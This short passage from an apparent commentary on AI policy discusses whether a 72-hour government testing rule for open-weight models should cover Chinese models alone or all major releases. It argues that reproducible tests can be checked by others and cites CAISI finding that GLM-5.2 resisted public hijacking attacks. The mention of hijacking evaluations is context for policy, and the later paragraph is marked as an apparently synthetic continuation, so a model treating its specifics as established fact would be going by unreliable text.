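Yet the magazine's argument about American software also supports some of the committees' concerns. If a country can use others' dependence on its technology as a weapon, governments have reason to worry about depending on Chinese models as well as American ones. Nor does a commercial motive make a test result false. When a laboratory tests open weights and publishes its methods, a researcher in Beijing can repeat the test on the same weights and check the score.

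If the 72-hour rule covered only Chinese models, the government would regularly issue warnings about one country's products, even if American open-weight models had the same weaknesses. The Commerce Department could make the rule fairer and answer much of the criticism by applying the deadline to every major open-weight release and publishing good results as prominently as bad ones, as CAISI did when GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.
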